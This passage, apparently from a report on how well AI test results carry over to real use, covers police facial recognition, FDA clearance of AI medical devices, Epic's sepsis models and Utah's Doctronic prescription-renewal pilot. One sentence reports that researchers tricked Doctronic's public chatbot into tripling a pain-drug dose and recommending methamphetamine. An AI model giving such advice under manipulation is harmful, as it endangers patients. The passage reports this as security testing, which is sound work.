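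But the prediction is weak because it depends heavily on one woman's walks. Without her five alerts, it would fall to about two, and roughly one run in nine would then have none. The laboratory also counted each walk once, even if two cameras saw it, whereas a street system's face count may include the same walk twice. The larger minimum face sizes should also have removed some errors.

The way false alerts are counted also leaves some doubt. Under their policy, Essex Police (2026) count an alert as false when an operator judges that the two images show different people, or when an officer speaks to the person and finds a mistake. Thirty of the 173 alerts led to no intervention, so nobody confirmed those identities in person. The log also records one "incorrect intervention" in a deployment with no incorrect alerts. Officers may have stopped the wrong passer-by after a correct alert, but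 if the software picked the wrong person, the police should have recorded a false alert under their policy.

The clean run is therefore compatible with the laboratory's test and closely matches the force's own history. At its past rate of four false alerts in 2.59 million faces, the force would expect about 0.5 in 353,000, so the clean run does not show that the updated software is better than the old. It also does not measure how many people the system missed. At the laboratory's identification rate, the system would have missed about 20 people on the watchlists while finding 173. At the Cambridge rate, it would have missed about 170.

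ID Tech Wire attributes the figures of 57 arrests and no false positives to an evaluation by the National Physical Laboratory, but they came from a supplier's announcement days earlier. The laboratory evaluated recordings from 2022 and found seven false alerts at that threshold.

### The police case

Police have good reasons to rely on the National Physical Laboratory. It knew who had walked past and when, so it could count how often the system failed to recognise someone on the watchlist, which no deployment record can show. It had also run NEC's algorithm on the same footage, so forces can compare the two products directly. And it published results by threshold and watchlist length, which anyone checking the figures above would need.

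The margin for error is also wide. Black women have the highest false alert rate of any group at 55, about one in 9,700 with a watchlist of Essex's average length. The true rate could be several times higher and still fall within the national limit of one in 1,000. An operator reviews each alert before officers approach anyone, and a mistake that gets past the operator usually leads to a short conversation. The claim that few innocent people will be wrongly stopped has held up well when extended from the laboratory to the streets of Essex.

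Facial recognition can also be compared with what police would do without it. Policing Insight reports that human observers make far more mistakes than algorithms at this kind of task. Lindsey Chiswick, who leads on facial recognition for the National Police Chiefs' Council, points to eight deployments in Croydon that led to 64 arrests. Chiswick argues in Biometric Update's *Met police director says live facial recognition beats accuracy expectation* that the same number of officers would have made far fewer arrests without the technology.

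These arguments about false alerts and arrests do not address Bland's concern, reported by Wilding and Booth, that a wanted person who walks past the cameras is more likely to be caught if they are Black. Some people will see no injustice in correctly identifying a suspect. Others will object that the system misses White suspects more often. A better estimate of the gap would not settle that disagreement.

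### The Metropolitan Police and the national database

The Metropolitan Police had better grounds than Essex for relying on its test result, because the laboratory recorded the footage at live deployments in 2022 to evaluate the NEC algorithm that the force used. When the results came out in 2023, London and South Wales officials said they gave the confidence to resume facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *UK police claim study support to resume live facial recognition deployments*.

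That confidence depended on the threshold. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, a research centre at Cambridge, welcomed the very low false-positive rate and noted that it did not vary significantly by race, age or gender at thresholds of 0.6 or above. Computer Weekly reported that at lower thresholds, more Black subjects than Asian or White ones had false positives. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) quotes the Metropolitan Police's later claim that "there are settings" at which demographic differences are not statistically significant. Essex uses almost the same words. But a threshold high enough to eliminate false alerts will also eliminate any difference in them, as happened with Corsight's algorithm at 63. The claim reassures the public only if the force commits to using such a setting and records the setting at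 every deployment.

Police also use facial recognition after a crime, to compare a photograph of an unknown suspect with stored images. The Police National Database holds millions of custody photographs, and in December 2025 the Home Office identified bias in the algorithm that searches it. The difference in errors between ethnic groups depended on the threshold. The pressures on the choice of threshold differ from those on the street, because an investigator with no suspect has an obvious reason to want a lower threshold, which returns more possible matches. In tests of a different product, Corsight's, lowering the threshold from 60 to 45 multiplied the false alert rate for Black participants by about 20.

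Checks by investigators are supposed to catch the extra errors. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) describes a police inspectorate report from November 2026, which found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Some investigators didn't know that a match was only a lead, to be investigated further before anyone acted on it. Others had searched with photographs that were blurred or showed several faces. Wilding and Booth describe a case in which police arrested a man for a burglary 100 miles away, in a city he had never visited, after retrospective software confused him with another man of South Asian heritage.

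## Medical devices cleared on similarity and used on other patients

Essex Police relied on tests of another company's algorithm without showing that the two products were alike. In the United States, a company can often get permission to sell a medical device by showing that it is similar to an earlier one. *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) reports that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised about 1,600 devices that use AI by September 2026, and that most had qualified this way. Hospitals then use these devices on patients who were not in any test, relying on the conditions premise that the people, places and data in use resemble those in the test.

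### Three routes to the market

Most companies take the 510(k) route, named after a section of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The company picks an earlier device with the same intended use, called the predicate, and describes how its own product differs. The FDA then decides whether the two are "substantially equivalent", meaning that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate despite any differences in technology. *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review* (Shapiro, 2014) estimated that 98% of devices that needed FDA review before sale came through this route.

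The evidence varies widely between applications. FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* describes the review as comparative and says it may include clinical data "as appropriate". The company does not have to test the device on patients as they come in for care. For software that reads scans, running the program on stored images may be enough.

The maker of a new kind of low- or moderate-risk device that has no predicate can ask the FDA for De Novo classification. The FDA then judges the device on its own evidence and can set conditions for the whole new category. Once authorised, the device can serve as a predicate for others, as the trade site MedDeviceGuide explains. Sepsis ImmunoScore, which took this route, is software that uses hospital records and laboratory results to estimate a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The FDA authorised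 it with specific requirements that apply after sale, according to Akin Gump's *FDA Authorizes First AI-Enabled Test to Predict Sepsis*.

The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires the company to show, independently of any earlier product, that the device is safe and effective. This usually takes clinical trials.

An authorisation covers stated "indications for use", which set out the device's purpose and intended patients. When the FDA (2026) cleared Bayesian Health's sepsis alert in April 2026, it said in its letter that the device was equivalent only "for the indications for use stated in the enclosure". According to Innolitics' *Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device*, those indications exclude monitoring how patients respond to sepsis treatment. Indications limit what the company may promote, but doctors can use a device in other ways on their own judgement. Indications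 usually describe kinds of patients rather than particular hospitals, so a company that tested its software in three hospitals may be free to sell it to thousands of others.

Bayesian Health (2026) called its clearance "regulatory validation". But as CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* points out, a 510(k) clearance means that the FDA found the device equivalent to a predicate, so it doesn't establish that patients do better when a hospital uses the device. MedTech Dive cites a 2022 study in which patients with sepsis were less likely to die in hospital if a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. This is encouraging, but clinicians may respond fastest on well-staffed wards, where patients would do better anyway.

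Some companies submit much more than the minimum. Suchi Saria, Bayesian's founder, told MedCity News (2026) that the company had spent years working with the FDA to validate its model in different hospitals and to evaluate missed cases and alert fatigue, the tendency of staff to ignore alarms that are usually false. A hospital cannot tell from the word "cleared" whether a company has done this.

### From one predicate to the next

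Each device is compared only with its predicate, so small differences can add up to a large one over successive clearances. Suppose a program finds 92% of wrist fractures and reviewers accept any new program within two percentage points of its predicate. The second program could find 90%, the third 88% and the sixth only 82%, even though each passed review. The FDA has no such fixed rule, and newer devices are often better than older ones. But comparison with a predicate does not by itself prevent such a decline, and the predicate need not still be on the market.

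Clearance based on similarity can also overlook differences in design. RAPS's *FDA Issues Guidance on Substantial Equivalence* gives the example of metal-on-metal hip implants, where a failure to appreciate how new versions differed from earlier ones had "disastrous effects on patients". Reynolds described the same problem in chains of benchmark evidence.

A recent clearance shows how much a device can differ from the predicate it is judged equivalent to. In December 2025 the FDA gave 510(k) clearance to UpDoc, whose software lets AI agents carry out some care-related tasks. McGuireWoods, a law firm, reports that the company calls it the first software device in which patients deal directly with large language models. If so, patients cannot have dealt directly with one in the predicate, and its safety record is no evidence of what a language model might tell a patient. The FDA may have had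 other evidence about that, but eight months later the FDA (2026) was still asking the public how it should evaluate generative AI devices before sale and monitor them afterwards.

Shapiro defends substantial equivalence as the right approach for most devices, and for many it clearly is. A slightly different blood-pressure cuff doesn't need a new trial to show that it is useful, because an engineer can compare it with the old one and see most of what matters. But two algorithms with the same inputs and purpose may behave alike on the patients they were tested on and differently on other patients, and nobody can tell this from their descriptions.

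### Missing studies and recalls

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, checked whether AI devices with less clinical evidence were recalled more often. They looked up 950 devices in the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and used the FDA's public summaries to sort them into those with no reported clinical validation, those tested on existing data and those tested in a prospective trial, which follows new patients. Sixty devices (6.3%) had been recalled, some many times, for a total of 182 recalls. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of these. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for the type of company, the medical specialty and whether the FDA had cleared the device since 2020.

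They also found that 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. We would expect early recalls if companies were discovering problems in use that a trial could have revealed. But publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices and accounted for 92% of the recalls. This may be because their products are in more hospitals, so more people can notice a fault.

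A second study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and Caiani, 2026), is less conclusive. It followed 903 devices, 43 of which had been recalled by the end of August 2024. Devices with missing information about clinical studies were recalled at 1.39 times the rate of devices with published studies, but the plausible range ran from 0.84 to 3.52. Because that range includes no difference, the study's conclusion that missing information was associated with more recalls is stronger than its data support. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department could not confirm the figures from Lee and colleagues.

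Neither study tests the conditions premise directly. A company that reported no validation may still have done some. More importantly, a company recalls a product when someone notices a fault, and an algorithm can work less well on one hospital's patients for years before anyone notices. Both studies also leave out software the FDA never reviewed, including the best-documented case of a score that did not carry over to new hospitals.

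### Epic's sepsis model

Epic Systems makes the electronic record software used in more than half of US hospitals. In 2018 it released a model that calculates every patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported that the model scored 0.76 to 0.83 at three sites on area under the curve, the measure of ranking used for the Chicago crime forecasts.

Epic's sepsis model spread without FDA clearance. Many sepsis tools have operated as general decision-support software without FDA review, according to MedCity News. Bayesian Health described its product, cleared in 2026, as the first continuous AI sepsis monitor to receive FDA clearance. Each hospital therefore had to decide whether Epic's figure applied to its patients, and hospitals commonly start using such tools without checking.

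In a study published in 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The area under the curve was 0.63. At the threshold they examined, the model raised alerts for 6,971 patients, or 18% of the total.

The table shows how that affected alerts, alongside an estimate of the results if the model had scored 0.80 with the same number of false alerts.

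| | Measured at Michigan (0.63) | Estimated for a score of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis who set off an alert | 843 | about 1,500 |
| Patients with sepsis whom the model missed | 1,709 | about 1,000 |
| Other patients who set off an alert | 6,128 | 6,128 |
| Share of alerted patients who had sepsis | 12% | 20% |

(The estimate assumes that the risk scores of patients with and without sepsis follow two bell curves of equal width. For a score of 0.63, the same assumption predicts that the model would catch 31% of cases, close to the 33% it did catch.)

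At the lower score, Michigan's patients therefore got several hundred fewer warnings than they would have at Epic's own figure. The difference mattered less to a nurse answering an alert, because even at Epic's figure, four in five patients flagged by an alert would not have had sepsis. A hospital worried mainly about false alarms already had reason to hesitate before any independent test.

Clinicians had also given timely antibiotics to most of the 843 patients the model caught. The model identified 183 patients they had not treated in time, or one for every 38 patients who set off an alert. If each check took five minutes, staff would spend about three hours finding each of these patients. Some hospitals might accept that workload, but they could not have calculated it from Epic's figure.

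### Other patients or another definition

Epic and the Michigan team measured different things, so a difference in patients does not fully explain the model's failure at Michigan. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified cases from billing codes and set the start of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria closer to the federal government's definition and discarded alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, who led the study, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed over the definition. Some of the drop from about 0.80 to 0.63 is therefore a failure of the measure premise.

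A later study separates the two explanations better, because one team measured the model's performance at nine hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports the study's results, which cover more than 800,000 patient stays. The area under the curve ranged from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72. The two hospitals with the most sepsis, at about 12% of stays, had the two lowest scores. Epic's definition cannot explain differences among these nine hospitals, so the patients and the way each hospital worked must have mattered. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* also reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

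Another Michigan study suggests that the model was partly repeating what doctors already suspected. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than chance when researchers gave it only data from before patients had received treatment or tests. Its first version used antibiotic orders as an input. Such a model can score well on old records, which already contain the doctor's order, yet give little new information to the doctor who wrote it.

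Patel and colleagues combined the three studies that met their criteria and got an average of 0.65, well below Epic's range.

### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a new model. The company changed the method, addressed the earlier criticisms and let each hospital tune the model on its own past patients. Epic reported scores of 0.83 to 0.86. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new model, while more than 100 organisations still ran the original.

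Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The data came from just after each system switched over, and they compared the health systems at whatever threshold caught 60% of the sepsis cases included in the analysis.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
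|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of alerted patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Epic's figures held up this time. Even the lowest score was close to Epic's range, and the new version outperformed the old one at every site. Local tuning, which all four systems had done, probably explains part of the improvement. Wong and colleagues therefore could not say how the model performs without tuning, and a hospital that skips it cannot rely on their results.

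The second row matters most to a hospital setting up the software. Emory caught 60% of cases with a threshold of 37, but Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch the same share. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have missed many more patients, even though its area under the curve would still have been 0.82.

The last row concerns patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arriving, before a blood count was available. Epic advises hospitals to ignore the model's predictions for such patients, so the researchers excluded them. At Michigan they made up 30% of cases. Counting them as missed lowers the share of cases the model caught from 60% to 42%.

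Wong and colleagues estimate that hospital staff would still have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case that develops within the next 12 hours. They did not study whether patients were more likely to survive.

### A score that held in new hospitals

Epic's Deterioration Index did much better than the company's first sepsis model. It predicts which patients on ordinary wards will die or need an unplanned move to intensive care, and some hospitals use it to send a rapid-response team. Epic had reported an average of 0.80 at three sites. Patel and colleagues combined seven outside studies, some prospective and others based on past records, with 542,983 patient stays in total, and got 0.79.

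The largest of these studies compared seven Yale New Haven hospitals, where scores ranged from 0.72 to 0.85. At Michigan, the index scored 0.80 both on 607 patients with COVID-19 and on 21,740 without it. However, a study of 500 other COVID-19 patients found a score of 0.63. A hospital that relied on Epic's figure would usually have been about right, but it could not have known in advance whether it was an exception.

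The difference probably arose partly because nobody disputes whether a patient has died or moved to intensive care. Epic and its outside testers were counting nearly the same events, whereas for sepsis they first had to agree on what counted as a case. Although the score was stable, its alerts were unreliable. At one threshold in the Yale data, the index flagged half of the patients who deteriorated, and 6% of its alerts were correct. At a higher threshold, it flagged 24% of those patients, and 14% of its alerts were correct.

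Sepsis ImmunoScore, the device that came through the De Novo route, also performed respectably outside its original data. *FDA-authorized AI/ML tool for sepsis prediction* reports an area under the curve of 0.81 in external validation. The device sorts patients into four risk levels, and in-hospital mortality rose with each level, from 0% to 1.9%, 8.7% and 18.2%. This supports using it to decide which patients to watch closely, but doesn't show that closer watching saves lives.

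### Software that needs no clearance

Congress exempted some decision-support software from device rules in the 21st Century Cures Act. Under FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which the agency issued on 29 January, software escapes regulation as a device if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and monitors.
2. It works from ordinary medical information, such as a diagnosis or a single laboratory result.
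3. It offers recommendations to a health professional and does not direct or replace that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that he or she need not rely mainly on the software.

The FDA relaxed the third condition in January 2026. It had treated software that gives a single recommendation as a device, but now says it will not enforce the rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, report that the agency made the changes without asking for public comment, which they call unusual for revisions of this size.

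Software for urgent decisions still falls under the rules. A program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking and blood pressure can benefit from the new policy, but one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours cannot, because the doctor would have little time to question it. The FDA's examples of devices also include software that detects sepsis and sends an alert. Epic's alerts seem to fit that description, although the guidance is not legally binding.

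For exempt software, clinicians have to judge whether the supplier's data represent their own patients, and the FDA recommends that the supplier describe the data well enough for them to do so. This helps if the supplier tested only adults and the patient is a child. It would not have helped much with Epic's first sepsis model, because its weakness became visible only when researchers counted thousands of cases. A doctor at Michigan who answered 25 alerts would have found about three patients with sepsis. If the model had scored 0.80, the doctor would have found about five, and nobody could detect that difference from experience on a ward.

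### Permission for versions that do not exist yet

A company that improves a cleared algorithm may need a new clearance, which discourages it from fixing problems. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lets the company include a plan in its original application that states what it expects to change, how it will test each new version and what risks the changes carry. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can release versions that fall within it without applying again. Changes outside the plan can still require a new submission (Mondaq, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

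Such a plan could make the system premise easier to defend, because the company commits to a test before it knows the result. A company might use one for the kind of local tuning that Epic offers, checking each tuned version on the hospital's own patients before it goes live. How much protection this gives depends on the test. If the plan lets the company check every version on the same stored records, the algorithm may keep improving on those records while hospitals see no benefit.

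### Is local evidence worth the delay?

The case against asking for more evidence is that it would delay tools that patients need now. According to Akin Gump, nearly 270,000 Americans die each year after developing sepsis, and CIDRAP reports that each hour of delayed treatment can reduce survival by 8%. If every hospital had to run its own study first, a useful alert would reach many of them years late. Martin Makary, the FDA commissioner, said that the January changes would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Critics of the previous policy had argued that it imposed conditions with no basis in the statute and held back new software, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

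The argument is strongest against a demand for new clinical trials at every site, which hardly anyone could meet. A local check of an alert is much cheaper, because a hospital already has the records and soon learns who developed sepsis. It can run the software without showing staff the alerts and count how many sepsis cases the software catches. About 90 cases are enough to estimate that share to within ten percentage points. At the rates in the study by Wong and colleagues, Michigan would see that many cases in just over a week and MetroHealth in about three weeks. Both would also learn what alert threshold to use, which they need to know anyway.

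The objection is serious for a small hospital with five cases a month, which would need a year and a half. It could pool its records with those of similar hospitals or rely on results from one of them. The model may also perform better there than the published studies suggest. Most of those studies come from large academic centres, and the second version of Epic's model did worse at the two systems that consisted of a single academic centre than at the two that served a broader mix of patients.

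The delay has also affected some companies more than others. Bayesian Health spent years preparing its evidence for the FDA while Epic's unreviewed model was running in hundreds of hospitals. Lighter rules for everyone would remove that disadvantage, but also one of the few reasons companies have to do the testing. Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that expire unless the company supplies confirming data. Patients would get the device just as early, but to keep selling it, the company would have to find out how it performs on people outside the original test.

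## A score from one medical task used to approve another

In January 2026, Utah agreed to let an AI system, Doctronic, do a different job from the one its makers had tested. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes the agreement as the first state-approved programme in the country to let an AI system legally take part in decisions to renew prescriptions. Doctronic can renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs, mostly for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The study the company offered as evidence concerned people with new complaints, such as sinusitis and flu.

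### The urgent-care study

*Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, 2025) studied 500 consecutive urgent-care visits from the first week of March 2025. Researchers at Doctronic carried out the study, and all eight authors own shares in the company. Each patient first typed answers to the AI, which wrote a note with at least four possible diagnoses and a plan for tests and treatment. A clinician then saw the patient by video and wrote a second note. The language model GPT-4 then compared the two notes.

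The AI's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 405 cases (81%), and at least one of its first four matched in 477 (95.4%). The model rated the treatment plans compatible in 496 cases (99.2%). A physician who reviewed the mismatched diagnoses found that in 36 cases the two diagnoses were the same condition in different words, so 81% probably understates the agreement. The physician preferred the AI's note in 35 other cases and the clinician's in nine, but could easily tell which note was the AI's.

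The 99.2% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the clinicians had the AI's note before they met the patient. One pair of notes in the study's appendix shows how this could matter. A woman of 41 had a sore throat, and the AI's note gave a virus as the most likely cause. It proposed a test for strep throat, with amoxicillin if the test was positive. The clinician learned that the woman's daughter had strep, diagnosed strep and decided to treat it. For the plan, the clinician wrote "Reviewed plan of care from intake with patient", where "intake" appears to mean the AI's note, so when GPT-4 compared the two plans, it was partly comparing the AI's plan with itself. It counted them as aligned, although only the AI had proposed testing before treatment.

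Hayat and colleagues did not follow up the patients, and they write that the findings "show agreement, not accuracy". They also acknowledge that seeing the AI's note may have biased the clinicians.

### How a renewal differs

Even a flawless urgent-care study would have tested a different task.

| | Urgent care, as tested | Renewal, as permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What is wrong, and what should happen next? | Is a drug that someone else chose still right, at this dose? |
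| Reason for contact | New symptoms | A prescription is running out |
| Facts that matter most | What the patient feels now | What has changed since the last prescription, such as kidney function, blood pressure or other drugs |
| Where the AI gets them | The patient's answers | The patient's answers, a photo of the label and a pharmacy record of past prescriptions |
| What the AI produces | Possible diagnoses and a plan | A renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days, or a referral to a doctor |
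| What happens next | A clinician sees the patient by video | At first a doctor reviews the renewal; later it goes straight to the pharmacy |
| How a mistake comes to light | The patient doesn't get better | Often through a blood test or a complication months later |

An AI's ability to diagnose new patients doesn't show that it can safely renew prescriptions. Renewal is often easier, since a doctor has already made the diagnosis and the patient has already taken the drug. But unlike someone with a sore throat, a person taking metformin for diabetes may feel well and not know that their kidneys are failing. An AI that is excellent at interpreting symptoms could still renew the prescription when it is no longer safe.

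Four months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy drew a similar distinction in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). It wrote that a patient's past records matter most in chronic disease, and that neither a pharmacy record nor a single conversation with an AI reliably captures the relevant changes. The urgent-care study provides some evidence that the AI can do the tasks both jobs share, such as taking a history, but almost none that it notices when a long-term drug has become unsuitable.

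### What the 99% did for the approval

Officials had the figure, because the company cited both the 81% and the 99.2% in its proposal. The company also attached the study and concluded that its AI can match the clinical decision-making of human providers. The proposal is part of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that the results convinced the company's founders that the system could renew prescriptions safely and "impressed" the Department of Commerce.

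But the company also wrote that the pilot's purpose was to validate the AI on refills, and the state said in the agreement that it was not endorsing the product. The January announcement did not mention the 99%. The figure therefore probably helped the company get a supervised trial, a much more modest use than justifying unsupervised prescribing. This evidence does not show what officials would have decided without the figure.

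The figure's meaning changed as people repeated it. Doctronic writes on its web page *Prescription refills* that board-certified clinicians "agreed with Doctronic's treatment plans in 99.2% of cases", but GPT-4, not the clinicians, compared the plans. According to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026), the Department of Commerce had said that the AI's "prescription recommendations" matched those of human doctors in more than 99% of cases. A reader would naturally take that to be about prescriptions like the ones Utah was letting the AI renew, which made a result about urgent-care plans look like evidence for the task premise.

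### The safeguards

The agreement provides much more protection than a score alone would. Doctors review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every renewal after it reaches the pharmacy, and from then on they check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The AI can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. It must refer complicated or contradictory cases to a doctor, and patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor at any point. Clinical experts removed several riskier drugs from the list before the launch, and the state can end the agreement at any time.

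The proposal also names what the company will measure in each phase, including how often doctors agree with the AI, but it doesn't set a pass mark for any measure. Officials will therefore have to decide what level of agreement is good enough after seeing the results, which makes the sufficiency premise harder to test.

The first phase would also be too small to reveal much about rare harm. Even if none of its 250 patients came to serious harm, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2%. A doctor would have checked each renewal, so the result would describe the AI and the doctor together.

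### The medical board and the state

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the system went live. On 20 April, 11 of its 14 members called on the state to suspend the programme immediately. They argued that each refill requires a doctor to reassess the patient, adjust the dose and look for side effects, and that patients who skip this may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board regards renewal as clinical work, so it disputes the premise in the company's proposal that the task is largely routine.

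The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that a doctor was still approving every renewal, so it was "already operating safely at the standard of care". That is a good reason not to stop the first phase, but it doesn't answer the board's concern about the third, when no doctor would see most renewals before they went out.

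The policy memo of 6 May contains a better argument for the later phases. Doctors' offices often approve refills from a queue with little individual review, and pharmacists in most states can issue some refills using only the record of past prescriptions. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and a patient who can't get an appointment may stop taking the drug. If the AI makes fewer mistakes than a hurried doctor working through a queue, patients could be better off. But showing that would require measuring the mistakes in ordinary renewals as well.

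The memo also relies on the drug list, which officials say excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet they propose blood tests for patients taking two drugs on the list, chlorthalidone (a diuretic) and apixaban (a blood thinner), and propose removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat. These changes are sensible, but they suggest that the original list did not address monitoring as fully as the memo implies.

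Security researchers tricked Doctronic's public chatbot into tripling a dose of pain medication and recommending methamphetamine. Axios notes that the system in Utah's pilot has some safeguards the public chatbot lacks. Anyone who cites the attack as evidence against the pilot must therefore assume, as the company must, that results from one system apply to another. The state's reviewers concluded that the pilot's safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

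### Five months of renewals

In May the state published results from the pilot's first five months, the first figures on the AI's actual job. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9% the doctor wanted more information, and a second doctor reviewed the case. Either the first or the second doctor approved the renewal in 97% of cases. The AI passed the remaining 28% of requests to a doctor, who thought this justified in 69% of them and overly cautious in the rest.

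For every 100 requests, the first doctor's verdicts work out roughly as follows.

| | Doctor would renew | Doctor wants a closer look | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommends renewal | 66 | 6 | 72 |
| AI passes the case on | 9 | 19 | 28 |

The AI and the first doctor therefore agreed on about 85 requests in 100. A program that renewed everything would have agreed with the doctor on about 75, because most requests are straightforward. A more useful measure is how many of the 25 requests that the doctor thought needed a closer look were referred by the AI. It referred 19, or about three-quarters. The share rises to about nine in ten if the second doctor's opinion settles the disputed cases. The urgent-care study could not have provided either estimate.

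The 97% approval rate is biased in the AI's favour because a second doctor reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, which could only raise the rate. If the second doctor had also reviewed the 66 renewals that the first approved, and had queried 9% of them, another six would have been in doubt. The 91% is the fairer figure. But a request for more information does not prove that a renewal was dangerous, and in the pilot's early months the company classed the disagreements it reported as posing at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk.

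These figures still measure agreement. The doctors worked for Doctronic and could see the AI's recommendations, and Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that doctors agreed with the AI as often as with each other. That is reassuring if the doctors are usually right, but two doctors who read the same incomplete history can make the same mistake.

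In a June letter to the board's chair, the American College of Physicians (2026) similarly argued that agreement rates alone do not establish that the tool is safe to use independently. It wanted independent, peer-reviewed evidence on whether the AI misses important problems, contributes to medication errors or works less well for some groups of patients. The college also warned of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too readily. This bias could also have raised the 91%.

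### Where the pilot stands

In July, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. A month later the pilot was still in its first phase, and the state had begun an independent review of the data and formed a working group with the medical board.

Under the agreement, doctors check every case in the second phase, but Fierce Healthcare describes them as checking only 10%. Checking fewer cases makes rare mistakes easier to miss. If one renewal in 200 were unsafe, doctors who reviewed 1,000 would find about five, while doctors who reviewed 100 would probably find none.

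Adam Oskowitz, one of the company's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since doctors had found many of its referrals too cautious. But the table shows 19 justified referrals alongside the nine unnecessary ones, and a more lenient system may approve some of those 19 renewals. The 91% would then apply only to the earlier version. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, warning of this kind of "scope creep", in which a company changes a tool after approval with less scrutiny than it faced at first.

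Utah has meanwhile extended the approach to other companies. In March it gave Legion Health a waiver for renewing psychiatric drugs. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October the state also had pilots with Nolla and August AI, and that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on. Each AI system needs evidence for its own task, which Doctronic's results can't provide.

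### A model alone and a model with a patient

The doctors who reviewed Doctronic's renewals judged them on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient taking a blood thinner forgets to mention a daily ibuprofen, the AI and the doctor may both approve the renewal. Tests of medical knowledge miss this problem because their questions usually include the relevant facts.

Andrew Bean, who led the review of 445 benchmark articles, measured the problem in a randomised trial with Rebecca Payne and colleagues. Their paper, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, was released in 2025 and published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. The 1,298 participants read medical scenarios from a set of ten and had to say what might be wrong and what to do about it, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama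 3 or Command R+), and a control group used any source they liked.

| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

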